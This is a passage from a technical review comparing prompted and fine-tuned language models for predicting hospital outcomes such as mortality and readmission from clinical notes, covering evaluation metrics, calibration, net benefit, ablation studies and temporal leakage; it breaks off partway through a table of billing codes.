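Without reasoning, the model predicted death for almost everyone. Reasoning improved the mortality predictions considerably but led the model to predict readmission for almost everyone. One case from the paper suggests why. For a patient with asthma who had just had an appendix removed, the medical reasoning model HuatuoGPT-o1 listed the chronic disease and possible complications of surgery as reasons the patient might return. A model can nearly always find some reason why a hospital patient could get worse, and it may give that reason too much weight if it has no data on how often such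 patients return.

With reasoning, the models prompted by Cao and colleagues were close to random guessing on readmission but not on mortality, although the paper describes them all as close to guessing. Guessing would give an average of 50% across the two mortality percentages. Gemini averaged 71% with reasoning, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B reached 76% with reasoning and examples.

Reasoning takes hundreds of extra tokens per patient. It also tends to make the probability of the answer word less useful, because "yes" is nearly certain to follow once the reasoning has ended in a prediction of death. The written reasoning also does not necessarily show how the model arrived at its prediction.

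### Fine-tuning a generative model

Fine-tuning usually keeps the question-and-answer format. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer word more likely after a given note and question. The loss is −ln of the probability the model assigns to that word, which is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section if only two answers are possible.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the model's tables of weights. For a table W with 8,192 rows and columns, the correction is the product of a table B with 8,192 rows and r columns and a table A with r rows and 8,192 columns:

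W′ = W + BA (times a fixed scaling factor)

With r = 8, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Jiang and colleagues used this setting to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on one machine with eight graphics processors.

Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with LoRA to give better probabilities. For each of 6,400 training questions, the model produced four pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability p. The reward was ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. For example, if the event was a patient's death, the patient died, and the four probabilities were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the rewards would be −1.61, −0.92, −0.69 and −0.36. Training then makes the reasoning that led to 0.7 more likely and the reasoning that led to 0.2 less likely.

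This raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799 and brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies. GPT-5 scored 0.795, and a difference of 0.004 on 500 questions is well within the margin of error. The study comes from Lightning Rod Labs, which used its own software for the training, and another language model produced the labels.

Like any trained model, a fine-tuned language model can learn flaws in its data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned HuatuoGPT-o1-7B on its own successful reasoning and reported 90.5% accuracy for readmission. They reported that the model identified 80.6% of readmissions, with no false alarms among roughly 500 other patients. Readmission is hard to predict in every other study here, so the absence of false alarms calls for a check that the data don't reveal the outcome.

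### Lang1: prompting and fine-tuning on the same hospital notes

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from NYU Langone Health, the hospital group behind NYUTron. In November 2025, Jiang and colleagues presented Lang1, a family of generative models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They pretrained it on 80 billion tokens from the group's records and 627 billion tokens of web text. The clinical text comes from 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023.

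The team tested models on NYUTron's five tasks, using notes from 2024. The prompted models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights), Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-weight Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output, and several smaller models. On four tasks, the zero-shot AUROCs ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. On the fifth, predicting death in the hospital, the best AUROC was 94.2%.

The table shows what fine-tuning added for two small models, one with clinical pretraining and one without. All scores are AUROCs in percent.

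| Task | Lang1-1B, prompted | Lang1-1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 56 | 96 | 62 | 95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 48 | 77 | 56 | 72 |
| Length of stay | 55 | 77 | 49 | 73 |
| Burden of chronic illness | 54 | 90 | 52 | 88 |
| Insurer's refusal to pay | 43 | 87 | 38 | 85 |

Fine-tuned Lang1-1B beat the best prompted model by 1.66 points (mortality) to 23.66 points (insurance). The paper reports that Lang1-1B beat other fine-tuned models by 3.64 to 6.75 points, but in the scores above, Llama 3.2 1B is only 1 or 2 points behind on three tasks. Most of the gain over prompting therefore came from fine-tuning on labelled data. As with NYUTron, clinical pretraining helped more when labels were scarce.

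Pretraining on notes alone was not enough for Lang1 to perform well on the five tasks. As pretraining progressed, its scores on reading-comprehension questions rose, but its zero-shot AUROCs on the tasks stayed close to chance or below it. Jiang and colleagues suspect that predicting the next word doesn't teach a model how notes relate to later outcomes.

Predicting mortality may differ from predicting whether an insurer will refuse to pay, because general medical knowledge helps a lot with mortality, particularly among patients from entire hospitals, of whom only 1.8% died. An insurer's refusal depends on contracts and local billing practice, which a model can hardly learn from textbooks or websites.

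The comparison somewhat disadvantages the large prompted models. Their scores came from the probabilities of the multiple-choice options, so DeepSeek R1 apparently had to answer without the reasoning it was built for, and GPT-4o's scores came from ten sampled answers per patient on most tasks. In fine-tuning, every model received only the first 512 tokens of each note, so models that can take much longer inputs could not benefit from that ability.

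A fine-tuned model can also fail on a task it wasn't trained for. Training Lang1-1B on readmission raised its AUROC for mortality from 56% to 84%, but training it on insurance refusals lowered that AUROC to 30%, meaning the model mostly ranked patients who died below those who survived. Training on all five tasks together avoided this and gave AUROCs within about a point of those from training on each task separately.

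### Why the results disagree

Some studies find that language models predict outcomes badly, and others find them nearly as good as trained models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers gave the models and how they turned the answers into scores.

**Heart failure.** *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) used French records of 2,254 hospital stays to predict death within three months of discharge. It prompted Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and MedGemma-4B to answer only 0 or 1. Their best F1 was 0.26, from notes alone, while a trained model that combined notes with structured data reached 0.48.

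About 11% of the patients died, so predicting death for everyone gives an F1 of 0.20. Several of the prompted results were almost exactly 0.20 because the models predicted death for nearly everyone. Mistral-7B predicted survival for every patient when given raw tables, but predicted death for most patients when the same tables were rewritten as sentences.

Qwen3-8B in the similar-patients study also predicted far too many deaths, yet it ranked patients well, with an AUROC of up to 0.858 for nearly the same outcome. The French study couldn't calculate an AUROC because its models answered only 0 or 1, so they may have contained more information about risk than their F1 suggests. The two studies also differed in language, patients and notes. American discharge summaries often state that a patient is going to a hospice, which makes death easier to predict, but excluding those patients lowered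 Qwen3-8B's AUROC only to 0.840.

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025) predicted an abnormal shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) from MIMIC-III physician notes. They used GatorTron-Base, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as encoders, without prompting them, and trained ordinary classifiers on their output. The larger models did no better than older ones, and simple word and document embeddings gave the highest AUROC (0.75).

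That is weak evidence against large models. The study had 442 patients, 87 of them with the outcome, so the test set contained fewer than 20 such cases. GatorTron's reported recall of 80.5%, averaged over both classes, is almost the same as the 80.3% a model would get by classifying every patient as normal. Preprocessing also removed all digits, common words and words of one or two letters, including laboratory values and the word "no". A model that can use context loses more from this than a model based on individual words.

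**Cancer survival.** *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol and eight older OpenAI models. The researchers gave each model a short description of a patient, written from structured data on stage, age, mutations and treatment, and asked for the probability that the patient would be alive at each of 21 points over ten years. For one of the two datasets, another language model had extracted the structured data from notes.

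For several cancers, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error in predicting survival time was within 10% of the error of a model trained on the same kind of patients. For prostate cancer in one dataset, GPT-5.6-Sol's error was smaller (5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for the trained model). But only 35% of those patients had died, and the researchers had to estimate the survival times of the others. GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients less accurately than the trained model for every cancer in both datasets. For the same prostate cancer patients, it put 75% of comparable pairs in the right order, compared with 82% for the trained model.

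A model can have a small average error and still rank patients poorly if it predicts the typical survival time for each cancer and stage but doesn't distinguish between patients within each group. Such predictions may be enough to give a rough answer to a patient who asks how long they have, but they are less useful for deciding whom to see first.

The best scores come from models fine-tuned on both notes and structured data. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* wrote 13 vital signs and other measurements from the first 48 hours in intensive care as lines of text and placed them before the MIMIC-III notes. Four fine-tuned generative models (Llama 3.1, Gemma-2-9B, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 8B and Qwen3 8B) predicted death in the hospital with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a conventional network with separate encoders for text and measurements.

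This is consistent with the French study, in which trained models also beat prompted ones. The much smaller encoder ModernBERT also reached 0.93, so the result isn't evidence for generative models in particular. Part of the lead over the conventional network probably comes from that network's older text encoder, which had an AUROC of 0.83 on notes alone, compared with 0.87 for ModernBERT.

| Study | Models | Input | Method | Result |
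|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Lang1 and others | Notes | Prompting, fine-tuning | Prompting good only for mortality |
| Turtel and colleagues | GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b | Notes | Written number, fine-tuning | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b level with GPT-5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | Notes | Answer-word probability | Good ranking, worse with examples |
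| El Khettari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, MedGemma-4B | Notes, tables or both | Answer of 0 or 1 | Far below trained models |
| Malhotra and colleagues | GatorTron-Base, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Notes | Use as encoders | No better than older encoders |
| Cao and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash, HuatuoGPT-o1, MedReason, MedGemma-27B | Codes turned into text | Prompting, fine-tuning | Prompting poor for readmission, better for mortality |
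| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol, eight older OpenAI models | Tables turned into text | Written survival curve | Similar error, worse ranking |
| *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* | Llama 3.1, Gemma-2-9B, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 8B, Qwen3 8B, ModernBERT | Notes and tables turned into text | Fine-tuning | Slightly better than separate encoders |

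Performance also depends on the task. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), gpt-oss with reasoning had an AUROC of 0.763 for mortality on MIMIC-IV, but every method tested was near chance for readmission. For diagnoses up to two years ahead, *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) found that prompted MedGemma-27B did worse than a fine-tuned BERT on five of six diseases. For heart failure, the AUROC was 0.736 for MedGemma-27B and 0.862 for BERT.

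Most of the prompted models in the table were small or at least a year old by late 2026. GPT-5.6-Sol is the most recent, but its input was structured data converted to text. The newest closed model tested on clinical notes is GPT-5, from 2025, and it did far better than the prompted open model in the same study. The failures of models with 4 to 8 billion weights are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest current models could perform on the same notes.

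### Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning

For a hospital with few labels, prompting is a reasonable start, particularly for mortality. Qwen3-8B ranked cancer patients about as well as word-count models trained on 264 to 1,733 labelled records per cancer. The hospital would still need some labelled patients to choose a threshold and correct the probabilities. It would also need to run the model on its own machines or use a service approved for patient data.

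With thousands of labels, fine-tuning is usually the better choice, and for tasks such as readmission it may be the only one that works. As with encoders, pretraining a model from scratch is harder to justify. Pretraining Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 graphics processors and cost an estimated $180,000. After fine-tuning, the model was 5 points better at predicting readmission than a freely available model of the same size.

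## Measuring performance and the gain from text

Most of the comparisons so far use AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital that wants to act on the ranking also has to know how many patients the model would flag, how many of those would die, and whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. If the hospital already stores vital signs and laboratory results as numbers, it should also find out whether adding the notes improves the predictions.

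### From a ranking to alerts

Suppose a model reads the discharge summaries of 10,000 patients, of whom 367 die within 30 days, the same death rate as in the 30-day dataset from MIMIC-IV (3.7%). The model's AUROC is 0.86, and the hospital chooses a threshold with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so the model flags 80% of the patients who die and 20% of those who survive.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
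|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 294 | 1,927 | 2,221 |
| Not flagged | 73 | 7,706 | 7,779 |
| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

Only 13% of the alerts are correct. Survivors outnumber deaths by 26 to 1, so the 20% of survivors flagged in error are a much larger group than the 80% of deaths flagged correctly.

Now suppose that 2,700 of the 10,000 patients die and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model flags 2,160 patients who die and 1,460 who survive, so 60% of the alerts are right. The model is no better than before, and its AUROC is still 0.86. Some research datasets have death rates this high because researchers rebalanced them, as in the ReMedi study. Readers can convert a result to the rate in their own hospital:

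share of right alerts = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over, which may not hold if the hospital's patients are very different.

AUROC does not show this problem. Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues (2026), in *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients*, grouped 56 models by how common death was in each model's data. The reported AUROCs and similar ranking measures had roughly the same distribution in every group, though the share of alerts that were correct must have varied widely.

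Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is even less informative. It is 80% in both versions of the example, but a model that flags no one would reach 96% in the first. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns against using accuracy for rare conditions for this reason.

### Precision, recall and the curve between them

Precision and recall apply to alerts as they do to lists of codes. Precision is the share of alerts that are right (0.13 in the example), and recall is another name for sensitivity (0.80). The F1 also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. It is 0.23 with 367 deaths and 0.68 with 2,700.

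Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should on average be best when the model gives the correct probabilities, and it should either leave out the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. Only F1 failed both criteria. It ignores the patients whom the model correctly predicts will survive, and researchers often calculate it at a threshold with no medical justification. Mu and Chen, for example, report F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and at the one that gave the highest F1 on their validation set, neither of which depends on the consequences of a false alert for a hospital.

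The precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis across all thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose one. Recall rises as the threshold falls. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is usually close to the average precision, which is easy to compute by hand by going down the ranking, noting the precision at each patient who died, and taking the mean.

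In the five-patient example from the first section, patient A died and ranks first, so the precision there is 1. Patient C died and ranks third, where the precision is 2/3. The average precision is 0.83, which happens to equal the AUROC. If the data contained ten copies of each survivor, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but C would rank twelfth with a precision of 2/12, and the average precision would fall to 0.58.

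A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the outcome rate, so an AUPRC of 0.30 would be eight times the chance level with 367 deaths but barely above it with 2,700. Papers should report the outcome rate next to every AUPRC, because AUPRCs from datasets with different rates aren't directly comparable.

Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare outcomes. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, made it their main measure because they consider AUROC too optimistic when few patients have the outcome. But Van Calster and colleagues think AUROC measures ranking correctly, and that AUPRC is lower only because it measures something else.

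*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how the two metrics differ. Correcting the order of two neighbouring patients in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises AUPRC more if they are near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a hospital that can follow up only its 50 highest-risk patients. It is less well suited to a hospital where missing a death is much worse than a false alert, because the missed deaths are further down the ranking.

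AUPRC can also favour groups in which the outcome is more common. McDermott's team simulated two groups with outcome rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the change to the ranking that most increased overall AUPRC. This improved the ranking in the higher-rate group and, in one version of the experiment, worsened it in the other. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. On real datasets, the pattern was mixed where the groups had similar outcome rates and clearer where the rates differed more.

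### Calibration

To check calibration, researchers group patients by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who died. The table shows this comparison for the 10,000 discharges, using invented predictions and an alert threshold of 10%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Deaths | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 6,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.5% |
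| 2% to 10% | 1,779 | 4% | 43 | 2.4% |
| 10% to 20% | 1,500 | 14% | 105 | 7.0% |
| Over 20% | 721 | 35% | 189 | 26.2% |

The model predicts about 593 deaths, but 367 occurred. If it estimates Mrs Doyle's risk of death at 14%, her doctor should know that only 7% of patients with such estimates died.

A reliability plot, or calibration plot, graphs the same information, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here all four points lie below it, so the model overestimates risk in every group, and the gap is widest at the highest predicted risk. Some papers report only the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group (2.3 percentage points here). This average depends on how the researchers form the groups, and readers can't tell from it whether the model overestimates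 or underestimates risk.

A model's predictions can also be accurate on average but wrong for the patients for whom accuracy matters most. Ismukhamedova and colleagues predicted death within 30 days of ICU admission. The average prediction of their model for structured data was only 0.5 percentage points below the actual death rate, but it was 3 points too low among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

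Established scores can have the same weakness. On their test set, SAPS-II had an AUROC of 0.793, but the probabilities from its published formula had a Brier score of 0.183, worse than the 0.095 that giving every patient the average death rate of 10.6% would have scored.

Hospitals can often correct a model's probabilities by fitting a small logistic regression that predicts local outcomes from them. This keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Van Calster's team did this for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUROC of 0.91 but predicted too few malignant tumours (there were 23% more than predicted). The correction moved the reliability plot closer to the diagonal but made accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold noticeably worse, so researchers choosing between the two versions by F1 would have kept the one with the worse probabilities.

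Few studies of clinical text check calibration. *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models* (Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 126 studies covering 145 prediction problems and found a calibration plot or measure for only 12% of the problems.

### Thresholds and net benefit

The right threshold depends on what staff will do after an alert. Suppose an alert leads to a conversation about end-of-life care, and the hospital would accept up to nine unnecessary conversations for each one with a patient who is about to die. Its threshold p is then 0.10. If the response were only a phone call, the hospital might accept 49 unnecessary calls for each useful one, which gives a threshold of 0.02. Researchers often instead pick the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This treats the two error rates as equally important, which they rarely are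 in medicine.

Net benefit uses the threshold to put true and false alerts on the same scale:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts, and n the number of patients. At p = 0.10, each false alert subtracts one-ninth as much as a true alert adds. In the example, the net benefit is 0.0294 − 0.1927/9, or about 0.008, which is equivalent to 80 true alerts per 10,000 patients with no false alerts.

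| Strategy at p = 0.10 | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 367 | 9,633 | −0.070 |
| Model as it is | 294 | 1,927 | 0.008 |
| Model after recalibration | 189 | 532 | 0.013 |

The last row shows how much poor calibration reduces net benefit. Of the 1,500 patients with predictions between 10% and 20%, only 7% died, so correct probabilities would put the group below the threshold. The hospital would lose 105 true alerts and avoid 1,395 false ones. That is about 13 false alerts for each true one, more than the nine the hospital is willing to accept. Net benefit rises by more than half, although the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same.

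A model's net benefit also has to exceed that of both simple strategies, flagging everyone and flagging no one. With 2,700 deaths, the uncorrected model's net benefit would be 0.200, which is far higher than 0.008 but only 0.011 more than the 0.189 from flagging everyone.

Hospitals and even doctors in the same hospital can disagree about p, so researchers usually calculate net benefit for a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

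Reporting the workload from alerts also helps. In Ismukhamedova's test set, finding 90% of the deaths required flagging 37 of every 100 patients, and 26% of those flagged died. Flagging only the 10 of every 100 with the highest predicted risk found 52% of the deaths, and 55% of those flagged died.

A positive net benefit on past records doesn't prove that patients would be better off, because the formula assumes that acting on a true alert helps as much as the threshold implies. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after a hospital starts using it and still harm patients by changing their treatment. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prediction, those patients may die as a result, and their deaths will make the model look accurate.

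### When a difference is too small to matter

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of patients, and its precision depends mostly on how many of them had the outcome. With 367 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.86 runs from about 0.84 to 0.88. Researchers usually calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a set of the original size, and then recalculate the score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

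Resampling for a confidence interval should draw patients rather than notes. The 30-day dataset has about 10,000 more notes than patients, and five summaries of one person's illness contain less information than summaries of five people. Treating notes from the same patient as independent tends to make the interval too narrow.

Another solution is to keep one stay per patient, but the choice of stay matters. Ismukhamedova's team kept the first ICU stay, which reduced 94,458 stays to 65,366. *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission*, by Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues, kept each patient's last admission. Nobody can apply this rule during an admission, because they don't yet know whether it will be the last. The rule also keeps the fatal admissions while discarding earlier ones that the same patients survived.

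To compare two models, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores on the same patients. Both models predict well or poorly for many of the same patients, so this interval is often much narrower than the intervals for the separate scores. In Ismukhamedova's study, the structured model's AUROC had an interval of 0.888 to 0.906, but the data ruled out a gain of more than 0.002 from any of the added inputs.

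Training also adds noise, because a network starts from random weights. The team trained each model five times and averaged the predictions, which raised the AUROC of the structured model from 0.891 for a typical single run to 0.897. A paper that compared the averaged predictions of five runs with notes against a single run without them could report a gain of 0.006 even if the notes did not improve prediction.

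Some published gains disappear under closer analysis. *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction* reports that adding eight findings from radiology text raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.616. The paper also resampled the data and accounted for demographic factors, and the average difference was then −0.002 (interval −0.035 to 0.032). Its main results table gives a much more favourable interval for the gain (0.029 to 0.089), so readers who check only the table would be misled.

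Even a real gain of one AUROC point may change little. It puts 100 more of every 10,000 pairs in the right order, but if those pairs lie far below the alert threshold, staff receive the same alerts. *From Sentiment to Signal* reports that, among 27,477 MIMIC-III patients, the tone of nursing notes was strongly associated with death, even after adjustment for SAPS-II. Adding tone to a severity-based model raised the AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.819, probably because patients with gloomy notes usually have bad measurements too.

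### The October 2026 intensive-care ablation

An ablation compares a model with and without one of its parts. Ismukhamedova and colleagues used one to measure what text adds in the first six hours of intensive care. During those hours, radiology reports are the only usable text in MIMIC-IV, and 19.6% of patients have one.

Their structured data were unusually complete. They calculated the average, lowest, highest and last value, and the number of measurements, for each of 317 kinds of bedside measurement and laboratory result. Adding age and sex gave 1,587 inputs. They excluded any value that staff entered after the six hours, even if it was measured earlier.

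For the text, they joined up to eight reports per patient, kept the first 256 tokens and encoded them with a biomedical transformer without fine-tuning it. They also tested the computer-generated measurements and comments from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The versions of the neural network differed only in their inputs. The outcome was death in the hospital within 30 days of ICU admission, and 1,042 of the 9,806 test patients died.

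| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, a score for organ failure | 0.731 | 0.276 |
| SAPS-II | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Logistic regression, structured data | 0.884 | 0.546 |
| Neural network, structured data | 0.8969 | 0.5809 |
| The same with ECG | 0.8964 | 0.5778 |
| The same with radiology reports | 0.8971 | 0.5813 |
| The same with both | 0.8969 | 0.5794 |

Adding the reports changed the AUPRC by 0.0004 (interval −0.0036 to 0.0044). Among the 1,904 test patients with a report, the AUPRC rose by only 0.0009 (−0.0092 to 0.0120). This second comparison excludes the patients without a report, who were the majority and could have diluted a benefit in the overall result.

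The reports seemed to help only in predicting death within 48 hours, where they raised the AUPRC by 0.0088 (0.0007 to 0.0174). This was one of twelve comparisons, so a single positive result could easily be due to chance. When the team removed patients who had died within the first six hours and retrained the models, the estimate became −0.0058, with an interval that included zero.

Nursing and physician notes from the first six hours, tested on MIMIC-III, also gave no reliable gain. However, that test set had only 263 deaths, too few to rule out gains smaller than about one point in AUPRC. The main result therefore applies only to early radiology reports, encoded fairly simply. A fine-tuned encoder might extract more from them, but the effect was tiny among patients who had a report, so there is little reason to expect much.

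A study that compared its model only with a severity score could easily reach the opposite conclusion. The network beat SAPS-II by 10 AUROC points without any text, even though SAPS-II used 24 hours of data and the network only six. With SAPS-II as the only baseline, the researchers could have credited the notes with an improvement that came entirely from better use of the numerical data.

### Studies in which notes helped

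*Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (Marafino, Park and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the best evidence that notes improve prediction. The study used logistic regression on the first 24 hours of data to predict in-hospital death among 101,196 ICU patients at three hospitals.

| Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest values | 0.831 | 0.265 |
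| All values, including trends | 0.899 | 0.434 |
| All values and words from notes | 0.922 | 0.545 |

Adding the notes to the full set of values raised AUROC by 2.3 points. Compared with using only the highest and lowest values, the gain would have looked like 9.1 points, but three-quarters of that came from using the measurements better. The gain from notes was similar when the team included only patients who were alive after 24 hours, so words written around an early death don't fully explain it.

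Even the 2.3 points may overstate what only text can provide, because the structured inputs included vital signs and laboratory results but not treatments. The terms most strongly associated with death included "ECMO" (a machine that replaces the heart or lungs) and "CVVH" (continuous dialysis), which hospitals often record as structured data too. Other terms, such as "pupils fixed", describe examination findings that may appear only in the notes.

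In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, adding text also raised the AUROC by 2.5 points and the AUPRC by 5.4 points, to 0.191. The text-only version performed close to chance, so repeating the test with reports shuffled between patients would help check whether the gain comes from their content. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) reports AUROC gains of about 2.3% for mortality and 3.0% for readmission from physician notes. The comparison model used drugs, procedures and conditions as context, but not laboratory results, which might have supplied some of the same information as the notes.

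Gains can be larger when the model predicts at discharge, with data from the whole stay. For patients with kidney failure, *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026) reports AUROCs about 0.1 higher with notes than without, and found discharge summaries and nursing notes the most informative. The quality of the notes may matter too. *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* found a smaller improvement in MIMIC-III than in a dataset with better and more complete notes.

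Adding text doesn't always improve a model. Kotula's team predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours for ward patients, training at one US centre and testing on 248,055 patients at another. They used software to extract medical terms from the notes and tried five ways of adding them to 55 structured variables. The best AUROC was 0.870 with or without the terms. The AUPRC was 0.199 without them and ranged from 0.158 to 0.208 with them, so some versions did worse than the model without them. *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes* found that combining text and structured data worked best on average in two of four tasks.

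Across the studies that Seinen and colleagues reviewed, models that used both text and structured data did better on average than models that used structured data alone. Text compared less favourably with structured data in intensive care than in surgery, probably because intensive care units record so much as numbers. The average gain may be inflated if researchers are less likely to publish studies in which the notes didn't help.

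### The comparison a paper must include

A paper that claims a benefit from notes must compare a model using structured data alone with one using structured data plus notes, for the same patients and the same prediction time. The structured model should use every relevant field available by then, including treatments, and the researchers should tune it as carefully as the model with text. A severity score is a useful extra baseline but can't replace the structured model. The paper should report a confidence interval for the difference in performance, calculated at the patient level, and the change in net benefit at a threshold that clinicians have chosen.

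Many papers don't allow this comparison. For 51% of the problems in Seinen's review, researchers reported only one type of input. Mahbub's team, for instance, predicted death from the notes of the first 24 hours with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.87, and left the comparison with structured data to future work. Those scores show that the notes contain information about who will die, but a hospital can't tell from them whether adding a text model would improve predictions based on the measurements it already has.

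## Checking for information recorded after the prediction time

Temporal leakage, which some papers call label leakage, is the use of information in training or testing that was not available at the prediction time. It inflates the test score because the model won't have that information when it runs on a new patient. A model that uses text can therefore beat a well-built baseline that uses structured data and still be useless on a ward, if some of its text was written after staff needed the estimate.

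Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, require an estimate at time t to depend only on what the record showed by t. They distinguish between when staff collect a sample, when the laboratory has a result and when clinicians can see it, which can be hours apart. Suppose staff take blood for a culture when Mrs Doyle arrives on Monday evening, and the laboratory reports bacteria on Wednesday. If the database files the result under Monday, a model that predicts on Tuesday gets it a day early. Corrections cause the same problem, since the final value in a database may differ from the one staff saw at the time.

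The usual advice, known as the "no time machine" rule, is to use no information recorded after the prediction time. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this rule is too simple and that researchers must also consider, among other things, how often the model predicts. A progress note filed at 3 p.m. is a valid input for the predictions an hourly model makes after that time, but not for a model that runs only once, at 8 a.m.

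### How later information gets into the text

Suppose a model must estimate on Tuesday at 8 a.m. whether Mrs Doyle will develop septic shock, which happens on Wednesday night.

| Route | Example | Does a filter on note times stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary used for an outcome of the same stay | The summary names septic shock | Yes, with the time of storage |
| Note finished or edited after its charted time | A doctor starts a progress note on Tuesday at 7 a.m. and adds to it on Thursday | Only if the database records the last edit |
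| Section rewritten with hindsight | The summary's opening history stresses the early signs of sepsis | No, because researchers treat the section as if it dated from admission |
| Phrase that announces the outcome | A nurse mentions treatment for shock on Wednesday night | Yes, if the note's time is right |
| Codes added to the text | A prompt lists "septic shock" among her diagnoses | No, because MIMIC's codes have no time |

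According to *From Sentiment to Signal*, doctors often write and sign notes late in the day, so a note entered at 4 p.m. may describe an examination at 9 a.m. If a researcher dates that note to 9 a.m., it may give the model information from the seven hours after the examination.

The same paper describes phrases close to the outcome as the main route for leakage in intensive care. Examples include the move to comfort care, limits on treatment, family meetings and bereavement support, all of which follow from a decision that staff have already made. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that "predicts" death as staff disconnect the ventilator at the family's request. The guide suggests counting contact with palliative care as part of the outcome, but the model then partly predicts a decision about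 care, as with the label that Suresh and colleagues used. Using a phrase that staff wrote before the prediction time is not temporal leakage, though the model may then be repeating the clinicians' judgment.

The choice of time window can also leak later information, and checking notes one at a time won't reveal it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes studies that use data from admission until the outcome for patients who have it, and from the whole stay for those who don't. Events typical of the days before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then appear mostly in the data of patients without the outcome. The model can learn to recognise the end of a stay, even if every timestamp is correct.

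### A mortality model that used only billing codes

In December 2025, Ramadan and colleagues reported the best measurement of how much one such route can affect a score. They trained three ordinary classifiers to predict death in the hospital using only the ICD codes from the same stay, excluding vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. The data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 MIMIC-IV patients.

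Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976 (95% interval 0.973 to 0.980), and two methods based on decision trees had 0.971 and 0.973. Published models that used the same data with many more inputs scored lower. The codes with the most weight in the logistic regression explain why:

| Code | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
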